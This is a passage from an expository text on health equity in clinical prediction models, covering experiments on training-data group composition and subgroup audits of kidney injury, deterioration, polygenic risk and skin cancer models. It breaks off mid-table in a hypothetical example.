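The same design can be used with measurements and questionnaires, which most health prediction models rely on. Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025), in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, applied it to Lifelines, a study that has followed 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands. Their models used information from the first visit to predict who would develop heart disease or type 2 diabetes by a follow-up several years later. They kept the size of the training set and the proportion of cases fixed.

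When the models predicted heart disease, their AUC for people over 50 rose until that group made up half of the training data, then levelled off. The AUC for younger people began to fall only when the over-50s exceeded about 60% of the data. The models also predicted heart disease better for one sex than the other, and somewhat better for one education level than the other, but changing those groups' shares had no visible effect on either gap. No group's share clearly affected how well the models predicted diabetes.

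Vethman and colleagues then added records of younger people, increasing the total size of the training data. A logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight for each input, became worse at predicting heart disease in older people. A more flexible model built from many decision trees was hardly affected. We would expect this from the example of two groups sharing one slope.

Alloula and colleagues studied why some groups' accuracy depends on their share of the training data while others' does not. They used four datasets: coloured images of handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They trained a base model on a random sample, then retrained it on 11 sets of equal size in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then fitted a straight line to the group's accuracy against its share. A slope of 0.05 means that accuracy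 was about 5 percentage points higher with a 100% share than with none. Slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14 across the three real-world datasets.

| Dataset and grouping | Slope, whole model retrained | Slope, only the last step retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: women and men | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays: White and non-White patients | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Chest X-rays: under and over 60 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
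| Chest X-rays: portable and fixed scanners | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| Skin lesions: women and men | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Skin lesions: under and over 50 | 0.049 | −0.011 |
| Skin lesions: source of the photographs | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Skin lesions: two random halves | −0.010 | −0.001 |

For chest X-rays, the type of scanner mattered more than the patient's sex, race or age. For skin lesions, the source of the photographs mattered most, but sex and age also mattered. The random halves indicate roughly how large a slope can arise by chance.

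The tiny slope for sex on chest X-rays does not necessarily contradict Larrazabal and colleagues' result, because the two experiments tested different things. Alloula and colleagues' base model had already learned from 33,237 images of both sexes before retraining, so "0% women" meant no women in the second round only. They also predicted a single condition, fluid around the lungs. When they trained models from scratch, the loss changed about ten times as steeply with a group's share of the data as when they retrained only the last step. A hospital adapting an existing model may therefore have less reason to worry about the mix of its own data than a developer starting from scratch, provided that the existing model was trained on data that included the group.

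They also checked whether a group benefits most from a larger share of the training data if it was scarce in the base model's data, if the base model performed poorly for it, or if the outcome was unusually rare or common in it. None of these three common explanations held in all the datasets. For example, X-rays showing support devices such as tubes made up less than a quarter of the collection, yet adding more of them hardly helped.

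### Groups that the model keeps apart

Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis, that whether a model needs training examples from both of two groups depends on its representations, the lists of numbers from which it makes its predictions. If sick people from both groups get similar lists, and healthy people from both groups also get similar lists, records from the two groups are nearly interchangeable for training, but if the lists differ between groups, the model needs examples from both.

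Telling odd digits from even ones is a simple test because the right answer is known in advance. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and the lists for red and green digits were no further apart than those for random groups. A model retrained without any red digits still recognized them. Small and large digits look different, and their lists were about twice as far apart. Accuracy for either kind fell sharply when the training set contained few of that kind.

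The earlier 2ε limit on how far a group's accuracy can change comes from this work. It proves half of the hypothesis, that when groups' representations are nearly the same, changing their shares of the training data has little effect on a group's accuracy beyond any change in overall accuracy. It does not prove that groups with very different representations will be sensitive to their shares, since one rule might still serve both. The proof also assumes that the representation stays fixed, and it covers accuracy but not calibration.

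The limit is also fairly loose in practice. For most groupings of X-rays and comments, it allowed accuracy to change by up to 25 percentage points, far more than it actually changed on the X-rays. For skin lesions, the limit exceeded 50 points even for random groups, probably because there were only 1,000 test images. Alloula and colleagues estimated ε by comparing the numbers in the lists one at a time and averaging the differences, which can miss differences that appear only in combination. A small measured separation is therefore less reassuring than the theorem suggests.

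Alloula and colleagues found that model performance was more sensitive to a group's share of the training data when the groups' representations were further apart. This held in all three real-world datasets, including when the team retrained the whole model or trained one from scratch (correlations between 0.33 and 0.93). To test whether separation causes this sensitivity, they trained an X-ray model with a penalty for keeping groups apart. Separation fell by about 13%, and the average slope of performance against group share fell from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy also dropped from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the model may have become less sensitive partly because it had learned less. The team describes this evidence as preliminary.

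The hypothesis can still help researchers decide which data to collect. In two large radiology models, the models' representations differed most by scanner type and angle of view, and less by age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing the retraining data by scanner or view raised average group accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

### Adding records from other hospitals

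Hospitals rarely replace one group's records with another's. More often, they have already trained on all their own data and add data from another source. This makes the dataset larger, but the added patients may have different illnesses and treatments, and their records may be kept differently.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) tested how adding training data from other hospitals affects models that predict which patients will die. It used 12 hospitals in eICU, a database of US intensive-care patients. Adding records from the same outside hospital raised the AUC by 0.08 at one hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

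Shen and colleagues' explanation is that a larger training set reduces random error but can also make the data less like the patients the model will serve. If a hospital with 1,500 records adds 4,500 from elsewhere, three quarters of its training data describe other hospitals' patients. For the measures of distance the researchers consider, the distance between the combined data and the hospital's own patients is at most the weighted average of the distances for each source. This distance can rise with every source added, and the increase may eventually outweigh the benefit of more records.

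The researchers judged how similar two hospitals were by training a simple model to tell their records apart. The easier the records were to tell apart, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to do at the other, although the correlation was modest (−0.30). Differences in the hospitals' mix of ages, sexes and races did not predict this drop in performance. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

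Changes that improved overall performance did not always help the worst-served group. With data from the three most similar hospitals, accuracy for that group rose from 58.3% to 83.3% at hospital 443 but fell from 75.0% to 50.0% at hospital 199, where the overall AUC improved. Shen and colleagues think small samples are the likely reason. Only 42 of the 2,529 patients at hospital 199 were Black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven, and one more wrong prediction would lower that group's accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

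Two of the same researchers studied how adding data affects different groups in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026). They used the same 12 hospitals and MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, treating its elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources. For each eICU hospital they trained a model on 1,000 of its own records. They then added either 1,000 records from another source or only that source's records from one ethnic group.

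Increasing a group's number or share of records in the training data did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. Choosing the source whose patients from the group most resembled those at the target hospital did not reliably help either, although a similar measure of resemblance had been useful for patients overall. At hospital 458, adding data from any source improved accuracy for White and Black patients but almost always worsened it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding more records from the same hospital sometimes even lowered a group's accuracy.

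The one exception was a neural network that reads measurements in sequence, for which all three strategies were significantly associated with better accuracy for Black patients. Tan and colleagues give this result little weight because it did not recur with other groups or other kinds of model, but it does suggest that the effect of these strategies depends on the model as well as the data.

These results give reason not to assume that added records will help, but they are weak evidence that such records have no effect, because many of the groups were tiny. In MIMIC-IV, adding emergency records to the model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points and raised it for White patients by 1.6, but the database had only 17 Black patients among the urgent admissions. The accuracy changes that one table lists for Black patients also appear under Asian patients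 in another. The correlation between Black patients' share and their accuracy is weak either way, at −0.20 as printed and about −0.25 after realigning the columns. Accuracy is also a crude measure when only 5% to 10% of patients die, as at most of the eICU hospitals.

### Choosing data or correcting the scores

Tan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy for a group did vary with mean discrepancy, their term for the difference between the proportion of the group that the model flags and the proportion that has the outcome. Part of this link is arithmetic, because if a model predicts death for 20% of a group and 10% die, at least 10% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. The researchers suggest adding the data sources that reduce this difference most. To do that, a hospital needs enough patients from the group with known outcomes to measure the difference.

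Recalibrating a finished model, by adjusting its scores to match observed risks, takes less effort than changing the training data. Tan and colleagues held back 200 records to recalibrate their models, drawn from the same mix of sources as the training data. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, middle or worst available source, with and without recalibration.

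| Added source | Black patients: without / with | Other patients: without / with | White patients: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 / +3.4 | +6.1 / +8.7 | +2.3 / +2.8 |
| Middle | +0.6 / +1.5 | +1.2 / +0.1 | +0.7 / +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 / −5.9 | −3.4 / −13.0 | −3.4 / +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing the right data matters more than recalibration, and that combining the two works best, even in the worst case. Their figures support the worst-case claim only for White patients. With the worst source, recalibration increased the loss for Black patients and made it much larger for patients in the "Other" group, though the margins of error are wide. A likely reason is that most of the 200 records came from White patients, so the correction fitted them best.

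The case for choosing data is also weaker than it looks. The team tested the two approaches by comparing the best source without recalibration with the worst source with it. They picked the best source from the test results, and the best of a dozen noisy results will usually look good even if the sources hardly differ. A hospital choosing in advance wouldn't have those results, and for Black patients the gain from the middle source was only 0.6 points without recalibration and 1.5 with it.

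### Removing records does not reproduce neglect

In most of these experiments, the researchers made a group scarce by leaving out some of its records at random. The records they kept were as complete and as accurately labeled as before, and the people left out were, on average, much like the people from the same group who stayed in the training set.

Removing records at random tests only the effect of having fewer records. In real hospital data, people may be missing because they could not afford a visit, and those who do appear may have had fewer tests. Vethman and colleagues trace the under-treatment of Black patients in the United States to a history of poor documentation and dismissed symptoms. Tan and colleagues note that faulty data collection can produce differences in labelling and missing values as well as in the number of records, and that changing the model can hardly correct these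 faults. Random removal may therefore understate the harm to a group whose few records are also of poor quality, and it may overstate what collecting more records of the same quality would achieve.

The design also works only for groups with a fairly large number of records, because researchers must fill an entire training set with one group and still have enough records left for testing. Meissen and colleagues left out Asian and Latino patients because there were too few images, and did not study race at Stanford because the training sets would have had only about 500 images. Alloula and colleagues caution that a slope near zero for White and non-White patients applies only to that coarse division. They also warn that others could misuse results like theirs to justify not collecting data from marginalized groups.

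In Lifelines, people with a non-Western migration background make up 1.3% of participants, compared with 3.2% of the population in the northern Netherlands and nearly 15% nationally. Vethman and colleagues had ethnicity data and wanted to study it, but the group was too small to test whether its under-representation made the predictions worse.

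## Tests of finished models, group by group

A hospital that buys a prediction model usually cannot change its training data and may not know who was in it. But the hospital can run the model on its own patients and compare the scores with the outcomes separately for each group. This test needs only the scores, the outcomes and a record of each patient's group. Researchers have tested models this way for kidney injury, deterioration on hospital wards, inherited disease risk and skin cancer, and found gaps between groups in each case. It is harder to tell how much of each gap comes from the training data.

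### Kidney injury: a model built on male veterans

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, common among hospital patients. By the time blood creatinine rises, some of the damage may be permanent, so doctors would like an earlier warning. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs presented a model trained on the records of 703,782 veterans. It predicted 55.8% of episodes up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alerts for every true one.

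About 94% of those veterans were men. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged in their original paper that the model performed worse for women, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. The model predicted 44.8% of women's episodes and 56.0% of men's.

DeepMind did not release the model, so Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan built an approximation of it and published their results in 2022. They used 278,813 stays at 118 veterans' hospitals, one per patient, with four fifths for building the model and 55,746 for testing it. They then tested it at the university's academic hospital, where half the patients were women. Of 165,359 stays there, they used 99,248 for testing and kept the rest for retraining.

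Every six hours, the rebuilt model used 1,467 inputs to estimate how far a patient's creatinine would rise in the next 48 hours. Stage 1 injury meant a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL or to 1.5 times the patient's usual level. Stage 2 meant at least double the usual level, and stage 3 at least triple or a level of 4.0 mg/dL. The worst category was a need for dialysis. For any injury among veterans, the rebuilt model had an AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.889 for the most similar DeepMind version. It lacked some of DeepMind's inputs, such as billing codes, so its results are for a similar model rather than DeepMind's own.

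The table gives the AUC for women, then for men, before and after retraining.

| Predicted injury | Veterans, before | Michigan, before | Michigan, after | Veterans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any stage | 0.794 / 0.819 | 0.848 / 0.844 | 0.854 / 0.849 | 0.789 / 0.818 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.764 / 0.775 | 0.650 / 0.662 | 0.814 / 0.824 | 0.743 / 0.760 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.711 / 0.839 | 0.763 / 0.827 | 0.855 / 0.886 | 0.691 / 0.828 |
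| Dialysis | 0.893 / 0.954 | 0.956 / 0.955 | 0.940 / 0.930 | 0.893 / 0.939 |

The gap between women and men was largest for stage 3 injury, a detail that short accounts tend to omit. Fierce Biotech reported that the model misjudged women at every level of severity, and *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a 2026 review, says that models trained on the veterans' data did worse in female populations. But at Michigan, when the original model predicted injury of any stage, it ranked women by risk very slightly more accurately than it ranked men.

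Among veterans, the model was also miscalibrated, overestimating women's risk of injury more than men's. Cao and colleagues suggest this could be connected to the lower sensitivity DeepMind had found in women. That seems doubtful, because scores that are too high should produce extra false alarms, not extra misses.

The researchers found no comparable gap between racial groups, possibly because about 20% of the veterans were Black.

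### Why retraining helped in one place and not the other

Among the veterans in the study, only 94 women developed stage 3 injury or worse. Cao and colleagues reasoned that if this shortage caused the gap, training on more women should close it. The rebuilt model was a sequence of 160 sets of decision trees, with each set correcting errors left by the ones before. They added ten more sets trained on 33,077 Michigan stays, half of them by women.

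At Michigan, retraining cut the gap in AUC for stage 3 injury from 0.064 to 0.030. Among veterans, the gap was 0.128 before retraining and 0.138 after.

The new trees were fitted to Michigan data, so they help women at another hospital only if measurements and outcomes are related in the same way there. The researchers first tested whether differences between the patients explained the model's worse performance for women veterans. Women at Michigan were more often White than women veterans (81% against 59%) and more often had heart failure (23% against 7%). The researchers therefore drew a sample of 3,119 Michigan stays by women that matched the women veterans in average age and in the proportions who were White, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. For stage 3 injury, the retrained model's AUC was 0.856 in this sample, almost the same as for all Michigan women and far above the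 0.691 for women veterans.

The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* reports Cao's view that patient characteristics do not fully explain the gap. Cao and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that veterans' hospitals care for women and men differently, though they did not identify any specific differences. One possible difference is undertesting of women, which would make both the inputs and the labels worse for women veterans, and records of women at another hospital would not correct that.

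The matching leaves room for other explanations, since it covered only four characteristics. Women veterans might, for example, develop kidney injury from different causes.

The number of women is also small. If a fifth of the 94 women with severe injury were in the test set, the veterans' figures for stage 3 are based on about 19 women. These women supplied 88 of the six-hour predictions, and the published margin of error (0.632 to 0.750 after retraining) is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if those predictions were independent. The fall in women's AUC from 0.711 to 0.691 is therefore poor evidence that retraining made the model worse for women veterans, but better evidence that it didn't help them.

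The improvement at Michigan also does not prove that adding women closed the gap there. The added records came from women at Michigan, but the model improved for men too. Men's AUC for stage 2 injury or worse rose from 0.662 to 0.824, almost exactly as much as women's. The ten extra rounds seem mostly to have adapted the model to the new hospital. Retraining a second copy on Michigan men alone would have separated the effect of adding women from the effect of adding Michigan patients.

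Not every model in this field shows a gap between the sexes. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) tested a model for intensive-care patients and found an AUC of 0.82 for both women and men in an external validation set. The AUC was also 0.82 for both Black patients and the comparison group. These results would fit an explanation based on testing, since creatinine tests are routine in intensive care, but the two models differ in many other ways.

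### Epic's Deterioration Index: three ratios in one number

Epic Systems supplies the electronic records for about 41% of the US inpatient market. Its Deterioration Index scores each ward patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and, like CHARTwatch, is meant to warn staff when patients are getting worse. Hospitals act on the score. Perry (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* that it alerts rapid response teams at 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals.

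Epic does not publish the demographic make-up of the Deterioration Index's training data or the index's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, tested its performance across these groups at eight hospitals in the US Midwest, three of them rural. The index ran from January to May 2021 without clinicians seeing the scores. If staff had acted on a correct alert and prevented a collapse, the alert would have looked false in the records.

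The analysis covered 13,918 hospital stays. In 1,436 of them (10.3%), the patient went on a ventilator, moved to intensive care or died. Byrd and colleagues took the highest score from each stay and found an AUC of 0.685. The index overestimated risk throughout.

To compare groups, they divided each group's result by that of a reference group, such as White patients or men. They did this for three measures, so that 1 means equal performance:

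- the AUC
- sensitivity
- precision, the share of flagged patients who do go on to deteriorate

They then combined the three ratios. The published figures are consistent with a simple average. If they used one, the 14% deficit for American Indian or Alaska Native patients means that the three ratios for this group averaged 0.86. The table entries marked "about" or "below" are inferred from that average.

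| Group | Stays | Deteriorated | AUC ratio | Sensitivity ratio | Precision ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 247 | 33 | above 1 | 0.64 | below 0.94 | 14% worse |
| Did not disclose ethnicity | 1,271 | 108 | 0.93 | 0.76 | about 0.74 | 19% worse |
| Black | 1,255 | 104 | about 1.15 | 1.21 | 0.97 | 11% better |

Averaging several measures can hide a bad result on one behind a good result on another. For patients under 60, the index's sensitivity was only 0.56 times that for older patients, but its precision was 1.56 times as high and the AUC ratio was above 1. On the average of these three ratios, the index looks at least 4% better for the younger patients, so a hospital that checked only the average would not see that the index missed a much larger share of the younger patients who deteriorated.

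For American Indian or Alaska Native patients, the separate ratios are more informative than the 14%. The index ranked these patients at least as well as it ranked White patients, but it flagged a smaller share of those who deteriorated. That suggests their scores were too low. However, scores that are too low normally also raise precision, as they did for patients under 60, and precision for this group was slightly lower.

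Thirty-three people who deteriorated are too few to resolve that puzzle. If the index had flagged 30% of White patients who deteriorated, a ratio of 0.64 would mean that it flagged about 6 of the 33 instead of about 10, a difference of four people. Byrd and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the gaps and call them exploratory.

A 2026 test of a frailty model, *Development and Internal Validation of an Electronic Medical Record–Based Machine Learning Model*, reports sensitivity of 84.8% for Indigenous patients and 87.4% for others. The 95% interval for Indigenous patients ran from 78.4% to 91.1% and contained the other group's entire interval. These margins of error show that the data are compatible with no gap and also with a gap of several percentage points.

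Byrd and colleagues propose that the gap for American Indian or Alaska Native patients might come from the label, because the hospitals might transfer White patients to intensive care sooner than equally sick American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Unequal transfer could explain the group's slightly lower precision, because some flagged patients who needed intensive care would never get there. It could not explain the lower sensitivity. If staff transferred only the sickest patients from the group, those patients would tend to have high scores, and sensitivity would go up. The explanation also fits poorly with the recorded rate of deterioration, which was higher for American Indian or Alaska Native patients (13.4%) than for White patients (10.5%).

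The larger deficit, for people who did not disclose their ethnicity, is based on 108 cases, so it is less fragile. But it is hard to interpret because these people are not a group with a shared history or biology. Some may have distrusted the question, and others may have been too ill to answer it. Byrd and colleagues suggest finding out whether these patients have a distinct pattern of illness.

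Any of these gaps might be different at other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the index, covering 542,983 hospital stays. The average AUC was 0.79, but individual results ranged from 0.63, in a small group of COVID-19 patients, to 0.85. Because the index's performance varies this much between settings, a hospital can't assume that the ratios from eight Midwestern hospitals apply to its own patients.

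### Genetic risk scores: accuracy that fades with distance

Researchers understand much of what causes the gap in genetic risk scores, whereas they had to guess at the cause in the kidney and deterioration cases.

At each of thousands of places in the genome, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a particular DNA variant. A polygenic risk score multiplies each of these counts by a weight and adds up the results. The weights come from genome-wide association studies, which look for variants that are more common in people with a disease or are associated with higher values of a trait, such as cholesterol.

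About 79% of participants in these studies have European ancestry, compared with 16% of the world's population, according to Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019) in *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities*. They built scores for 17 traits, such as height and blood counts, from European data in UK Biobank, a large British research database. They measured accuracy as the share of the variation in a trait that the score explained. Compared with accuracy for people of European ancestry, average accuracy was about 37% lower for people of South Asian ancestry, 50% lower for people of East Asian ancestry and 78% lower for people of African ancestry.

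This can happen even if every variant has the same biological effect in everyone. One reason is linkage, the tendency of neighbouring stretches of DNA to be inherited together. Because of linkage, a study often picks up a harmless marker that sits near the causal variant. The marker is a good stand-in only if the two are usually inherited together, and how often they are depends on a population's history. In African populations, which are older and more diverse, the stretches inherited together tend to be shorter, so a marker that is nearly always next to the causal variant in Europeans may often appear without it in people of African ancestry.

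The other reason is allele frequency, meaning how common a variant is. A variant that almost nobody carries explains little of the difference between people, however strong its effect. For a trait measured in standard deviations, the share of variation that one marker can explain is at most

2p(1 − p) × β² × r²

where p is the frequency of the causal variant, β is its effect per copy, and r² measures how closely the marker tracks it, from 0 to 1.

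Suppose that β is 0.1 everywhere. In population A, the variant has a frequency of 30% and r² is 0.9, so the marker explains up to 0.38% of the variation. In population B, the frequency is 5% and r² is 0.4, so the marker explains up to 0.04%, about a tenth as much, even though the variant's effect is the same. The formula gives the best case because it assumes that the marker's weight has been re-estimated in B. A weight carried over from A will usually be wrong as well, like the shared slope in the earlier example.

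A study of Europeans is also unlikely to detect variants that are rare in Europe. For instance, variants of the gene *APOL1* that raise the risk of kidney disease are common in people with recent West African ancestry but almost absent in Europeans.

Martin and colleagues compared scores built from equally large British and Japanese studies, and those built from Japanese data generally predicted better for Japanese people. The problem for Japanese patients was therefore a shortage of suitable data rather than traits that are harder to predict.

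In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained scores for 84 traits on White British participants in UK Biobank and applied them to patients in Los Angeles. They measured each person's genetic distance from the centre of the training data and found that accuracy declined steadily with distance, with a correlation of −0.95 averaged over the traits. Comparing a few broad ancestry groups can instead make accuracy appear to drop abruptly between groups.

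Even among patients with European ancestry, the group that the scores supposedly fit, accuracy was 14% lower for the most distant tenth than for the closest tenth. The scores were about as accurate for that most distant tenth as for the closest tenth of Hispanic patients. A test that reports only one accuracy figure per group would miss both the decline within the European group and its overlap with the Hispanic group.

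Distance also correlated with the scores themselves for 82 of the 84 traits. If scores rise or fall with ancestry for reasons unrelated to actual risk, a single threshold will flag too many people in one group and too few in another, which is a separate problem from lost accuracy.

Researchers have since tried to correct both problems. Lennon, Kottyan and colleagues (2024) describe how the eMERGE network, a group of US medical centres, prepared scores for ten diseases to return results to 25,000 people. The network used data from 13,475 participants in a diverse national study to adjust the average and spread of each score to a person's genetic ancestry. This corrects the drift, but it can't restore accuracy that the score has lost, because it hardly changes how the score ranks people with similar ancestry.

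More diverse data is the remedy for poor accuracy in under-represented groups, but in a study of human height, including over a million people of mainly non-European ancestry did not close the gap. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) analysed 5.4 million people, about a quarter of them from these groups. The 12,111 variants they identified explained around 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10% to 20% among others. The regions of the genome involved and the sizes of the effects were similar across ancestries, so they attribute the remaining gap mainly to differences in linkage and allele frequency.

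Height is much easier to study than disease, because everyone has a height and anyone can measure it. For diseases, differences in diagnosis and living conditions add to the genetic causes.

### Skin cancer: a proportional sample and a gap that is mostly arithmetic

HAM10000 is a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions from Austria and Australia that many research groups have used to train and compare skin cancer classifiers. It doesn't record skin tone, but an earlier estimate put darker skin at about 5% of the sample. That share is roughly in line with the difference in melanoma rates, which are about 22 cases per 100,000 people with lighter skin and 0.9 per 100,000 with darker skin.

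In *Predictive Representativity* (2025), Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues asked whether a proportional sample is enough. They trained five standard image classifiers on HAM10000 to separate malignant from benign lesions, then tested them on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia. Of these, 107 showed lighter skin (types I to III on the Fitzpatrick scale, which grades how skin reacts to sun) and 58 showed darker skin (types IV to VI).

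Their measure, also called predictive representativity, is the model's result for a group minus its result for everyone. For the best classifier, ResNet50, precision was 0.780 overall and 0.484 for darker skin, a difference of −0.296. For lighter skin, the difference was +0.118. They propose counting a model as transferable to a new population only if such differences stay within a limit that the people affected by its use have agreed on beforehand.

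Precision was much lower for darker skin with all five classifiers, which means that many of the lesions they flagged were harmless. Morales-Forero and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are more likely to mistake cancer for a harmless lesion in people with darker skin, but the measure of missed cancers is sensitivity, not precision. The counts for ResNet50, calculated from the published rates, show the difference.

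| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions | 79 | 19 |
| Correctly flagged | 70 | 15 |
| Missed | 9 | 4 |
| Benign lesions | 28 | 39 |
| False alarms | 8 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 79% |
| Specificity | 71% | 59% |
| Precision | 90% | 48% |

Three quarters of the lesions on lighter skin were malignant, compared with only a third of those on darker skin. That difference alone lowers precision on darker skin, because there are fewer cancers to find and more harmless lesions to flag by mistake. If ResNet50 had matched its lighter-skin sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 71% on the 58 darker-skin images, its precision there would still have been only about 60%. If the darker-skin images had contained the same proportion of cancers as the lighter-skin images, its actual sensitivity and specificity on darker skin would have given a precision of about 84%.

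Between 5 and 12 points of the 41-point gap in precision come from a difference in how well the classifier works, and the rest comes from the mix of lesions in the test.

Accuracy and the F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) also depend on that mix, and both showed highly significant gaps. Sensitivity and AUC do not depend on it, and their differences were not statistically significant for any of the five classifiers. Sensitivity was lower on darker skin for four classifiers and higher for one. There were only 19 cancers on darker skin, so each additional one that a classifier finds raises its sensitivity by about five percentage points.

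With numbers this small, a real gap could easily go undetected, and there are good reasons to expect one. HAM10000 leaves out some types of lesion that are common on darker skin. In people with darker skin, lesions often appear on the palms and soles, and a classifier trained mostly on other parts of the body has few examples of these to learn from. A proportional sample can also be too small. Five per cent of 10,015 images is about 500, spread over seven kinds of lesion.

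Still, the test cannot show that HAM10000's make-up caused the gap. Some of the classifiers did badly on the Colombian images whatever the skin tone. DenseNet121's specificity fell from 65% on HAM10000's own test images to 39% in Bogotá, with almost no difference between skin tones. VGG16 flagged every benign lesion on darker skin as malignant, but it also flagged 25 of the 28 on lighter skin. Cameras, lighting and the choice of patients may have differed between the collections. Only some of the Bogotá diagnoses were based on a biopsy, so some labels may be wrong. To isolate the effect of skin tone in training, researchers would have to add images of darker skin to the training set and repeat the test, as in the experiments with X-rays.

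The most practical finding may be that this comparison was impossible on the original HAM10000 data, because nobody had recorded skin tone.

### Between a gap and a harm

A performance gap harms a patient only if someone relies on the score and would have done better without it. In two of the four cases, no one was relying on the score. Unlike the same agency's suicide-risk model, the veterans' kidney model was not in widespread use when Cao and colleagues published their results, and the agency told reporters it was still studying different approaches. At the Midwestern hospitals, the Deterioration Index ran where staff could not see its scores.

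Byrd and colleagues took a first step towards measuring harm by reviewing the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated, to see whether a warning might have made a difference. Of the 43 events they could judge, they considered 23 clearly not preventable, 16 unlikely to be preventable, and none clearly preventable. Most of the patients were already known to be critically ill or had been moved to intensive care for closer monitoring. If this is typical, many of the patients whom the index failed to flag lost little, because doctors already knew they were seriously ill.

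But fifty records are too few to compare groups, and the average could be misleading here as well. An alert helps most when staff have not noticed that a patient is declining. If nurses check on some patients less often, or take their complaints less seriously, those patients depend more on the index, and the same drop in sensitivity would harm them more. To check this, a hospital would need to count how many of the patients missed by the model were also missed by staff, for each group.

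## Why group-by-group scores can mislead

A group-by-group test can show a gap where a model serves two groups equally well, or miss a real gap. Many tests include only a handful of cases from the smaller group, so chance can distort the scores. The scores can also mislead if the groups differ in their mix of patients, if doctors missed more cases in one group, or if the records of who belongs to which group are wrong.

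### Small numbers

If 20 people in a group had the outcome and the model flagged 16 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from about 58% to 92%. If the model had flagged 160 out of 200, the interval would run from 74% to 85%. The interval narrows as the number of people with the outcome grows. When the risk of the outcome is 5%, it takes about 400 patients to get 20 such people.

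Comparing two groups is harder because both figures are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between sensitivities of 80% and 70%, a test needs about 290 cases in each group. Even if the larger group has so many cases that its sensitivity is practically known, the smaller one needs about 165. The test of the Deterioration Index had 33 cases among American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and the Bogotá images included 19 cancers on darker skin. (A monitor that watches for a fall in performance over time faces the same shortage.)

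Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with heart ultrasound scans in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*. They tested two published models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, on 599 scans from a Boston hospital. The dataset has three fixed test sets of 120 scans each. The table shows results for one model, SAMIL, which sorts scans into three grades of severity. Balanced accuracy is the share of each grade's scans that SAMIL sorts correctly, averaged over the three grades.

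| Group | Scans in each test set | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100 to 106 | 73.6% | 62.7% to 83.8% |
| Black | 4 or 5 | 62.7% | 0% to 100% |
| Asian | 6 or 7 | 59.7% | 33.3% to 100% |
| Latino | 3 to 8 | 88.7% | 33.3% to 100% |

On average, the model appears to work less well for Black and Asian patients, a familiar pattern, but the intervals are so wide that they rule out almost nothing. The other model, PanEcho, had an AUC of 1 for Latino patients in two of the test sets and 0 in the third, which contained only three scans from Latino patients. Even the comparison between women (80.5%) and men (69.8%) was inconclusive. Feeney and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to call either model suitable for these groups.

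Testing many groups can show a gap where none exists. If a hospital makes 20 independent comparisons on a model with no gaps, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Sometimes a group has enough patients but too few confirmed outcomes. A hospital may have scores for everyone but outcome labels for only a few hundred patients, since an expert can take up to 15 minutes to label one medical image. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) use each group's labelled records to fit a formula that estimates the chance of disease from the model's score and other patient information. They then apply the formula to the group's unlabelled patients and calculate sensitivity from the estimated chances.

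In tests on health records and medical images, this method cut the variance of the results by about half, as much as doubling the number of labelled patients would. But it assumes that the labelled patients are a random sample, so it doesn't suit outcomes known only because a doctor ordered a test. It also can't make up for a group that barely appears in the hospital's records.

### A perfect model with unequal scores

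In a hypothetical hospital, every patient has a risk of 2%, 10% or 40%, and a model scores each one correctly. The hospital flags everyone with a score above 30%. Two groups of 1,000 patients have the same number of cases but a different mix of risks.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 2% risk | 700 | 550 |
| People with a 10% risk | 200 | 390 |
| People with a 40% risk (flagged) | 100 | 60 |
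| Cases | 74 | 74 |
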